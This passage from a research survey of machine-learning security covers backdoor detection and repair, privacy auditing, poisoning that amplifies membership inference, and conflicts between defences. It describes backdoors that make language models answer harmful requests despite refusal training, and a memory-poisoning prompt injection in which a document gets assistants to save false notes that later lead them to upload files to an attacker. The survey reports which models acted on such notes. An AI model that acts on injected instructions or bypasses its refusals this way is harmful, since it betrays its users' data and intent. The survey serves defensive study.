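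An operator can instead check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes the model's answer on it, while changing at most a share ε of all answers. The defender then sees either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger. Given unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of telling which is about

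max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c is a constant. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which those models can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, d × ε is only 0.001.

The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then takes a vote of their predictions on the input in question. If the suspect model deviates very rarely, most of the new models have no deviations in their training data, so they predict the original answer. This makes rare triggers easier to catch, even though small amounts of poison are harder to find in the training data. But a network with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the formula gives a useful guarantee only for extraordinarily rare triggers.

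With realistic computing power, this defence works for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. It fails for general programs if the attacker can obfuscate them. For small decision trees with evenly spread yes-or-no inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster check that flags any input reaching an unusually deep leaf. A leaf 20 questions down receives about one input in a million, which makes it a good place to hide a special case.

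### Why outsiders can't verify a privacy guarantee

A program that claims to be private can also hide a special case, such as protecting everyone except one patient, whose record acts as a trigger. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked whether an auditor can verify differential privacy just by running a program and reading its outputs. They proved that any guarantee an auditor can verify efficiently this way is weak enough for an attacker to break efficiently, by telling some pair of datasets apart.

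Suppose a hospital's program prints one patient's record once in a trillion runs, and never prints it if the patient is not in the data. This violates differential privacy with δ at zero for every value of ε, but an auditor would need about a trillion runs to see it. However many runs the auditor does, a leak could be too rare to show up in them. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that no tester with a finite number of queries can verify differential privacy when δ is zero.

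A δ of one in 100,000 permits such rare leaks, but an auditor might need a million runs to catch a leak that happens twice as often as permitted. Those runs would produce about 20 leaks where the guarantee allows 10. The auditor also has to test the right record. If records have 30 yes-or-no fields, any of about a billion possible records could set off the leak.

If the auditor can't trust a description of the algorithm, the description doesn't solve the problem. Even the code isn't enough in general. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) notes that verifying privacy from a program's code is complete for coNP^#P, a complexity class that computer scientists believe is intractable.

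Access to the internals helps because most real programs aren't arbitrary. Cebere and colleagues say that most violations come from programmers connecting the standard noise functions to the rest of the code incorrectly. An auditor who trusts those functions can use a replay tool such as Re:cord-play instead of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. This works better for accidental mistakes than for sabotage, because a saboteur can make the program leak only when the data contains one rare record.

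### Defences that don't depend on detection

A buyer can prevent some undetectable backdoors by controlling the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack changes only those. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, in which case only one server would need to be honest. Such proofs take much more computation than the training. They also don't suit a buyer who relies on the supplier to choose the algorithm.

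If developers train in-house and protect their code, weights and random numbers, an outside attacker can tamper only with the data. Reliable records of where the data came from then help developers trace poisoned data to its source. Bogdanov and colleagues note that their backdoor could help establish a model's provenance, because only the trainer can produce the secret and anyone can check it with two queries. This would prove who trained the model, but not that they trained it honestly.

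A buyer who can't control the training can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The obvious method, further training, is unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change it at all. In Khilar's experiments, the attackers had not done this, yet 17 backdoors still worked 99% of the time on average after one pass of fine-tuning on clean data.

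Another method is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor whose trigger is a small change, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But the noise must be larger than the trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor whose trigger is a larger change.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the defender knows something about the correct answers. Suppose the bank knows that the right score is close to linear, as in the earlier formula 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.4. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6 should score −0.4, but a backdoor approves this exact combination. The bank never submits it. It moves the values by a random amount in one direction and then by the same amount in the other, and averages the two scores:

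| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Average | | −0.4 |

The average is the correct score, and the bank didn't need to know about the backdoor to get it. Repeating this with other random amounts would protect against the occasional query that hits a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) develops defences of this general kind. According to Christiano and colleagues, it gives efficient methods for tasks whose correct answers are almost linear or almost polynomial. It is hard to think of a comparable rule for a chatbot's correct answers.

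## Does fixing one weakness make another worse?

A defence against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. A repair may also be incomplete, leaving part of a backdoor in the model.

### Ways to repair a model

The most reliable repair is to remove the bad records and retrain the model from scratch. This takes as much computation as the original training, and the developer needs the training data and a good idea of which records are bad. A company that downloaded the model usually has neither, so it has to change the finished model or filter its inputs.

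| Repair | How it works | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train a new model without the bad records | The training data and a list of bad records | Full cost of training |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on clean examples | Some clean data | Often leaves the backdoor working |
| Pruning | Remove or weaken the neurons that the backdoor uses | A way to find those neurons | Can damage ordinary abilities |
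| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the bad behaviour | The trigger, or some clean data | Can erase useful knowledge too |
| Input filtering | Reject suspicious inputs, or blur out the trigger | Examples of normal inputs | Leaves the backdoor in the model and affects some honest users |

A developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without having its trigger. In Selective Amnesia, which Reese and colleagues describe, the developer first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its ordinary task. The developer then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. None of these contains the trigger, so the backdoor should not return.

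### TrojAI's repair rounds

TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, began to test repairs in its second phase. NIST gave the research teams models without saying which had backdoors, sometimes with a few example inputs. The teams returned repaired models, with an input filter if they wanted one. NIST then ran them on clean and triggered inputs that it had held back, and calculated a score called fidelity:

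fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack's success from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Very different repairs can get the same score. A repair that halves the attack's success without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but halves the accuracy.

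The table shows three repairs from the image round.

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues also give the last score as 0.94. Pruning did the most harm to models that had nothing wrong with them, so a company that pruned every model it downloaded as a precaution would seriously degrade the sound ones.

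The best method uses a separate network that compares the model's internal activity on an input with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects the activity on the input. The network learned this from 288 street sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors triggered by small patches. It may do worse on other kinds of trigger. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 29%.

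Language models proved much harder to repair. Fidelity for these models is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of accuracy. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to the trigger 66% of the time.

The score of 0.52 overstates the result, because a team that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The formula's first factor is set at 1 for clean models, so such a team would score 1 on the clean models and 0 on the others. The leaderboard's average MMLU scores for clean, backdoored and all models imply that about 43% were clean. The entry that weakened the attack most, to 40.5%, left the models with an MMLU score of 25%, which is what guessing gives on questions with four options.

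### Newer repairs for language models

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting and then removing one of their own. They mainly studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For each trigger t, they measured the average change in the model's internal activity h when they added the trigger to a prompt x:

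change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, changed the middle and later layers in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between their changes was 0.8 to 1, where 1 means exactly the same direction. For triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. All the triggers may therefore make the model answer instead of refuse through much the same internal change.

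To repair the suspect model, the defender first trains it to answer 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, the word "BadMagic". The defender then trains it to refuse requests with that trigger, hoping this also disables the hidden trigger. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse when given 99 harmful requests with the hidden trigger.

| Hidden trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
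|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 75% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 71% | 2% |

Llama's answers to ordinary questions did not get worse, but Mistral 7B's average helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The defender also has to know what the hidden backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a hidden backdoor that produced harmful answers. They did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

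Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, prune more selectively. They search for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, note which neurons react differently when such a string is present, and shrink those neurons' weights. This affected about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Across five models and four attacks, the original triggers' average success rate fell from 65% to 2.5%, compared with 30% after ordinary pruning and 23% after fine-tuning.

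The average for fine-tuning combines very different results. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 1 to 3% of the time on three models, but more than 50% of the time on the two Llama models. The selective method needs careful adjustment, because Li and colleagues found that shrinking the weights too far ruins the model. However, they give two different values for the factor they used, 0.01 and 0.1.

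### Why a repaired model may not be clean

Only someone who knows a backdoor's trigger, such as a researcher who planted it, can check whether it still works after the repair. A defender using the dummy method can check only the dummy trigger, which may be misleading. In the Shakespearean case above, the dummy trigger no longer worked on any of the 99 requests, but the hidden one still worked on seven.

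Even after zero successes in 99 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

A backdoor can also have more triggers than the attacker intended. Most of the strings that Li and colleagues found were gibberish unrelated to the original triggers, but they worked about as often. Pruning disabled both the original and the unintended triggers in these tests, but a defender can't try every string to check that none still works. And if no efficient test can detect a backdoor, as in the cryptographic constructions of the last section, then no efficient test can confirm that a repair has removed it.

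Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still unsolved. A buyer with good evidence of a backdoor should therefore replace the model if there is an alternative, and otherwise treat repair as a way to reduce the risk.

### Robust models can leak more about their training data

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership tests on image classifiers trained with six defences against crafted inputs, including adversarial training. Three of the six were designed to make the model's robustness provable. All six made membership easier to infer. The researchers measured the leak as

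advantage = 2 × (accuracy of the membership test − 50%)

so guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. Compared with ordinary training, the defences raised the advantage by a factor of up to 4.5 on a set of faces, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on pictures of clothing.

Adversarial training causes the leak because it trains the model to give the same answer for a training record and every slightly altered version of it. Each record therefore influences the model's behaviour over a whole region, whereas ordinary training fits the answer only at the record itself. The model can be trained this way only on the records it has, and it does less well on new ones. One robust CIFAR-10 model was 99% accurate on its training images and 87% on new images, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model.

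An attacker could exploit this gap by guessing "member" whenever the model classifies an image correctly. If half the tested images are members, this rule is right for 99% of members and 13% of non-members on the robust model, or 56% overall, compared with 52.5% on the ordinary model. The attacker's advantage is therefore 0.12 on the robust model and 0.05 on the ordinary one. Tests that use the model's confidence can do better.

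Since these figures are averages, a developer who uses adversarial training should also run a test such as LiRA at a very low false positive rate.

### Poisoned data can expose other people's records

Membership tests usually assume that everyone who supplied the data was honest. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest contributor can make these tests much more effective. They added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10 to help reveal whether one chosen image was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the test's true positive rate from 7% to 59%.

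The researchers also planted a six-digit canary in a model's training text. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to extract it from the trained model, but only 230 after adding 64 poisoned sentences to that text. The canary's exposure therefore rose from about 7 to 12, out of a maximum of about 20.

The attacker wants the original copy of the chosen record to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding more copies wouldn't work, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was in the data.

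Suppose a bank uses a vote of the five most similar past borrowers to predict whether an applicant will repay. An attacker wants to know whether a certain customer, who repaid a loan, is in the bank's data. The attacker adds four exact copies of the customer's details (two marked "repaid" and two marked "defaulted") and one near-copy marked "defaulted", then asks for a prediction for that customer.

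| Is the customer in the file? | The five nearest records | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 repaid, 2 defaulted | Will repay |
| No | 2 repaid, 3 defaulted | Will default |

If nobody else in the file is as similar, the prediction reveals the answer with certainty. Neural networks don't allow such an exact calculation, but poisoning can make an ordinary record leak as much as an outlier, so the records that were safest before lose the most privacy.

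*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a whole class at once. They added 1,000 aeroplane pictures with wrong labels to 10,000 clean training images. General features of aeroplanes no longer predicted the label, so the model had to learn details of individual pictures. The AUC of a membership test on aeroplanes rose from 0.69 to 0.93. In a second version, the poisoned images had correct labels and looked natural, so a person checking the data would probably miss them. For this version, the attacker has to know which pretrained network the victim is building on.

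The danger is greater when several organisations train a model together. Tramèr and colleagues found that a participant who supplies half the data can cut the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records by a factor of eight. Hospitals can use cryptography to hide their records from one another during training, but this doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

A hospital that tests its model only on honest data may therefore conclude that a typical patient is safe, even though a few malicious records could expose that patient. If the hospital accepts data from outside, it should also repeat the test with poisoned data. It could pick a sample of records, add several mislabelled copies of each to the training data, retrain the model and measure the leak again. Searching the data for near-identical records with conflicting labels might catch the simplest attacks, since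 Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide their poison.

### What differential privacy does about poisoning

Differential privacy limits what one record can reveal in any dataset, including a poisoned one. If ε is 1 and we ignore δ, a membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most e × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members, whatever data the attacker adds. A true positive rate of 59% at the same false positive rate would require an ε of at least ln(0.59 / 0.001), or about 6.4.

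Differential privacy gives much weaker protection against attacks that aim to change the model's predictions. Its limit applies to one record at a time. If an attacker adds k records, they can together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to

e^(k × ε)

With an ε of 1, ten records are enough to raise this factor to about 22,000. With 250 documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, the limit is too loose to be useful.

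The clipping used in private training may weaken a poisoning attack in practice. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect attacks they were not designed for, reports mixed evidence. Some studies found that private training made models more resistant to poisoning, but another attributed the improvement to the particular settings for clipping and noise. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower ε means less risk from poisoning.

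Private training also reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. Duddu and colleagues report that it widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that a lower ε widens it further. Unusual records tend to have large gradients, which clipping cuts the most. A hospital that protects its patients' records this way could therefore get worse predictions for patients with rare diseases. If its task is simple, a small model may provide reasonable privacy without losing much accuracy.

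### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues trace most of these side effects to two causes. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they measure for each record i:

memorisation(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

A defence that changes overfitting or memorisation also affects any attack that exploits them. If 90% of models trained with a patient's record classify it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, the record's memorisation is 0.6, the difference between the two rates. The table summarises the surveyed studies.

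| Defence | Risk from adversarial examples | Risk from poisoning | Risk from membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Adapted attacks still work | Higher |
| Outlier removal | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Differential privacy | Usually higher | Unclear | Lower |
| Rules for equal treatment of groups | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Explanations given with predictions | Higher | Higher | Higher |

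Outlier removal is a standard way to clean poisoned data, but it can expose people whose records were previously safe. Once the most unusual records are gone, the retrained model memorises the next most unusual ones. Debugging with explanations also involves a trade-off, because explanations help a developer find faults but also show an attacker where the model's decisions change. A bank, for example, can use explanations internally without giving every applicant the full details.

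The survey also offers a way to predict untested effects. It lists factors such as dataset size, model size and how differently the model treats records it was trained on and records it wasn't. If a defence increases a factor, and a risk grows with that factor, the defence probably increases the risk. Duddu and colleagues used this method to predict the effects of two untested combinations, then ran experiments, and the results matched both predictions. They predicted, for example, that rules for equal treatment would make it harder to reconstruct training records, mainly when each record has few fields.

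The method explains known results better than it predicts new ones, because its factors often lead to conflicting predictions. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and according to four of them, the defence should reduce the membership leak. In experiments, it increased the leak. To predict this correctly, an expert has to decide that the difference between members and non-members matters most.

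### Which defences work together

Defences can also interfere with one another. A common rule of thumb is that two defences are compatible if they apply at different stages, such as one before training and one during it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, found that this rule did worse than random guessing. Its balanced accuracy, which weights compatible and incompatible combinations equally, was 40% on eight combinations from earlier studies and 36% on 30 new ones.

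Under the paper's own rule, two defences should work together if the later one neither blocks something the earlier one relies on nor undoes the earlier one's changes. This rule scored 90% on the eight earlier combinations and 86% on the new ones.

The table lists some of the pairs in their survey. A watermark here is a harmless backdoor that owners plant in their own model to recognise copies of it. Dataset inference is a test for signs that a suspect model was trained on the owner's data.

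| Pair | Compatible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and protection against poisoning | Yes, if the training method is designed for both | Both reduce the influence of unusual inputs |
| Adversarial training and dataset inference | Yes, with an acceptable loss of performance | The check takes place after training and leaves the model unchanged |
| Adversarial training and a watermark | Usually not | The training suppresses the watermark |
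| Differential privacy and a watermark | No | The model has to memorise the watermark |
| Adversarial training and differential privacy | Only with specially adapted methods | A simple combination does worse on new data |

Some conflicts can be worked around. A watermark can survive adversarial training if it alters the input more than the training does. A repair that removes unknown backdoors would probably remove the owner's watermark too, so the owner should check afterwards that the watermark is still there.

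The experiments covered only classifiers, so the rule may not apply to chatbots. The rule also predicts only whether each defence will still do what it was designed to do. Two compatible defences could still make a third attack easier. For example, adversarial training and outlier removal might make membership inference easier.

Developers can measure such effects directly. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents an open-source library that covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. None of the 11 earlier libraries that Waheed and colleagues examined was designed to test how a defence affects risks it doesn't target. A developer can use AMULET to attack a model before and after adding a defence, for example to see whether private training makes a language model more or less vulnerable to a backdoor. Waheed and colleagues say that a comprehensive evaluation of these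 side effects is still missing, so a developer who adds a defence or repairs a model should repeat all the white-hat tests the model passed before.

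## Where is research heading, and do practitioners use its tools?

Researchers usually test a defence against one attack on one model. Companies run their models inside larger systems, where an attacker can combine several attacks or bypass the model by stealing an employee's password. In recent surveys of the field, researchers call for defences against combined attacks. Researchers who study practitioners are asking how often anyone attacks a model at all.

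### How surveys divide the field

In *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, an early overview, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks by stage (training or use) and by the attacker's abilities and goal, much as NIST's taxonomy does now. They called defence against attacks on a model in use "largely an open problem". They also wanted a theory of how sensitive a training method is to its data. Such a theory would help with both security and privacy, because poisoning and membership inference both depend on how much a few records can change a model.

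Many later surveys covered a single attack, such as poisoning or model extraction. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) argue that covering attacks separately hides the connections between them. They classify attacks by what the attacker starts with and what the attack targets. In their table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.

| Direction | Attacks |
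|---|---|
| Data to data | Breaking the encryption of protected data; removing watermarks |
| Data to model | Poisoning; harmful fine-tuning; jailbreaks |
| Model to data | Model inversion; membership inference; extraction of training data |
| Model to model | Model extraction |

One attack can make another easier, as when a copied model helps an attacker reconstruct training data. Attacks can also hinder each other. For example, a model's owner can alter its answers slightly so that any copy trained on them learns a backdoor, which makes the stolen copy risky to use.

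Some attacks fit the scheme badly. For example, a jailbreak changes only the prompt but is in the same row as poisoning, which changes the model. Wang and Luan cover adversarial examples only briefly because they leave them to earlier surveys. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the simpler division between training and use, and discusses security together with bias, privacy, uncertainty and explainability.

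The lists of unsolved problems have changed more than the categories. In 2018, researchers were still looking for a defence that reliably stopped even one kind of attack on a model in use. That problem remains. Wang and Luan compare six families of defence, rate four "partially effective", and say the other two detect attacks without preventing them. The open problems they list now include defending against several attacks at once, adapting defences as attackers change tactics, balancing security against usefulness, and agreeing on benchmarks that include chains of attacks.

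### Are researchers defending against the right attackers?

In a May 2025 talk, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan criticised the field's adversary models, also called threat models. Asokan wants researchers to state how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, how many queries the attacker can send, and whether the attacker snoops while following the rules or breaks them.

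Asokan also objects to loose terms such as "adversarial attack", which is redundant because all attacks are adversarial. The objection to "adaptive adversary" seems to be that researchers should assume every attacker knows the defence, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

Asokan's main example of a neglected attacker comes from disputes over stolen models. An honest owner watermarks a model by training it to give chosen wrong answers to a secret set of inputs and registering the set with a timestamp. Researchers have mostly studied suspects who try to remove such a watermark from a copy.

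A dishonest accuser can also make it look as if a competitor copied their model. The accuser creates adversarial examples that fool many models in the same way, registers them as a watermark, and then tests the competitor's model. That model gives the expected wrong answers even though nobody copied anything, and the watermark's timestamp is genuine. To prevent this, a judge could generate every watermark, which would create a bottleneck, or check how each owner made theirs, which would take substantial resources.

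### Several attacks at once

Wang and Luan want researchers to launch attacks together or in sequence, because one attack can strengthen another, as poisoning did for membership tests in *Truth Serum*. The researchers would report how well the most successful attack worked, how much one attack strengthened another, and how much the defence reduced ordinary performance. At least one test attacker should know the defence and combine attacks deliberately. Asokan and colleagues work on the same problem with AMULET, their library for measuring side effects. A defence that kept every attack in such a test weak, with little loss of accuracy, would be clear progress.

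Many attacks exploit the same internal representations, so blocking one can help another. Wang and Luan cite evidence that adversarial training may make a model easier to extract. They also propose defences that choose, for each query, whether to refuse, alter the answer or just monitor. The operator may learn only much later whether an attack succeeded. A fixed test set would miss these delays, so they suggest testing these defences on a continuous stream of queries and adding up the harm.

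### Tests for the largest models

Researchers have run the strongest membership tests, backdoor scanners and verification tools only on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Tests that need fewer resources would help, and so would knowing when a result on a small model predicts the result on a large one. The evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues' poisoning result carried over from small models to larger ones, but the accuracy of one backdoor detector that inspects parameters did not. The evidence would be convincing if researchers published a prediction with a margin of error before training the large model, and the later measurement fell within that margin.

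### Agents with memory and tools

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or sending files. If it also keeps notes between conversations, a document it read weeks earlier may cause a bad action.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document, such as a web page, that the user gives to an AI assistant. Instructions in the document get the assistant to save a false note about the user, for example that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. The note has no effect until a later conversation where it seems relevant.

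The researchers measured whether the assistant saved the note, whether the system retrieved it later, and whether the assistant then acted on it. The table gives three of the six models' results for notes meant to change an agent's actions. The last two columns come from separate tests on tasks related to the note.

| Model | Note saved | Note retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
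| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude's main protection is that it rarely saves false notes. A false note that got in some other way would still affect most related tasks, but a developer who measured only the final outcome might conclude that Claude ignores such notes. Across the six models, the whole attack succeeded on 3 to 66% of related tasks. On the commercial web interface, 24 of 25 attempts against Claude worked, but the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded.

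Warnings in the model's instructions helped much less once the attacker took them into account. An optimised warning cut the share of false notes that Kimi K2.6 saved about a user's preferences or beliefs from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack designed around the warning raised it to 64.6%. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity did better, detecting the attack with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's commercial model usually can't see that activity.

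A good defence would keep false notes out even when the attacker knows how it works. For forensic debugging, the agent should also record which document each note came from, so an investigator can trace a bad action to its source.

### Provenance of data and models

Many developers depend on data and models they didn't make. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models. Knowing the supplier doesn't always protect them. In a Microsoft guide to AI security reports, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) give the example of a company that collects prices from a trusted financial website. If an attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, the company trains on false data from a source it trusts.

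Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs of how a supplier trained a model, and on watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies a model by traits it already has. Asokan reports that watermarks tend to be fragile and make models less useful, while some fingerprints take a lot of computation and others can match the wrong model. Researchers want evidence that an ordinary buyer can afford and that neither a dishonest supplier nor a dishonest accuser can fake.

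### AI systems as auditors

Automated attacks already expose weaknesses that people miss or have no time to look for. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to break 30 language-model challenges run by the security company Dreadnode. Only 5.2% of the attacks used automation. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. People chose when to automate, so part of the gap may reflect their skill or the challenges they picked.

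The problems an auditor finds don't show how many it missed. Testers also disagree about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people trained in reinforcement learning described it as an exploration problem, while others brought different assumptions from their own fields.

Researchers could measure what an AI auditor misses by planting, say, 20 faults in a model and counting how many the auditor finds and how many false alarms it raises. The auditor's makers must not know the faults in advance. Agents would also show progress by scoring much higher on a fresh set of published defences than they did in *AutoAdvExBench*.

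### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. When asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose data poisoning, 6 model stealing, 4 model inversion, 4 backdoors, 3 membership inference and 2 adversarial examples. These add up to 29, although each organisation had one vote. The researchers suggest that the fear of poisoning was partly due to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages.

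Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools and 3 said they secured their machine learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against these attacks. One analyst worried far more about phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

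Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got round one of their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself:

- Three described attempts to fool a finished model. One involved job applicants who used spam to improve their chances. The other two involved image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
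- Two described poisoning. In the more detailed case, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

The other 19 answers were too vague to classify, or described data breaches and ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power. Attacks on models may be rare, or organisations may fail to notice them. Practitioners who knew more about such attacks were more worried about them, so some who knew less may have underestimated the risk. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data, but keeping outsiders out would not have stopped the labelling workers.

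The most recent evidence comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which examined documents published by 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 15 acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems, while 35 acknowledged the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks. The study estimates that 2.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge the vulnerabilities. Its weighting implies that only one of the 100 companies sampled from the lower ranks did so.

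These figures measure only disclosure, and a company may test its models without saying so publicly. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. The surveys of practitioners don't fill this gap. The 2022 survey counted general precautions, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, and found more of these at organisations that had experienced an attack, expected one or had used AI for longer. We still don't know how many organisations run a membership test, a backdoor scanner or a privacy audit.

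### Do real attackers work like academic ones?

The best-known criticism of academic attacks is that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) attributes it to Apruzzese and others, who could not identify a real attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these models' parameters and usually can't query them. Attackers are also limited in what they can change, because the features of network traffic depend on one another. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

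The 2023 survey supports part of this criticism. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box search for adversarial examples, but 34.6% gave enough access for a black-box search. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries respondents allowed with the number published attacks needed. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer this question.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
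|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on numbers of queries that are rare in practice. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. By these figures, about 24% of respondents' systems would allow enough queries for such an attack, so the mismatch between research and practice is smaller than their conclusion suggests.

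The survey's criticism of poisoning research is also dated. Of 16 poisoning papers in a review it used, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, which few respondents' systems would allow. Since then, Souly and colleagues have planted backdoors in language models with a tiny fraction of that share. The survey is also limited because its respondents were volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, who described only the kinds of access they knew about.

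Attackers can also use the rest of the method without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the most successful one and repeat. The victim would see only the altered file, not how the attacker found it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses such a search. Cruder methods are often enough, though, as with the cropped and blurred phishing pages that got past a commercial detector.

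Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the research. A gradient search may poorly predict what criminals will do next year but still help developers quickly find weaknesses in their own model. A company deciding how to spend its security budget also needs to predict likely attacks, and should start by considering what access outsiders actually have.

### Reporting and grading a model fault

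When a researcher reports a security flaw in software, the flaw gets a severity score out of 10 and an identifier in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The identifier lets everyone who has to fix the flaw refer to it by the same name. For example, a flaw that let attackers run their own code through Internet Explorer became CVE-2020-0674, with a base score of 7.5.

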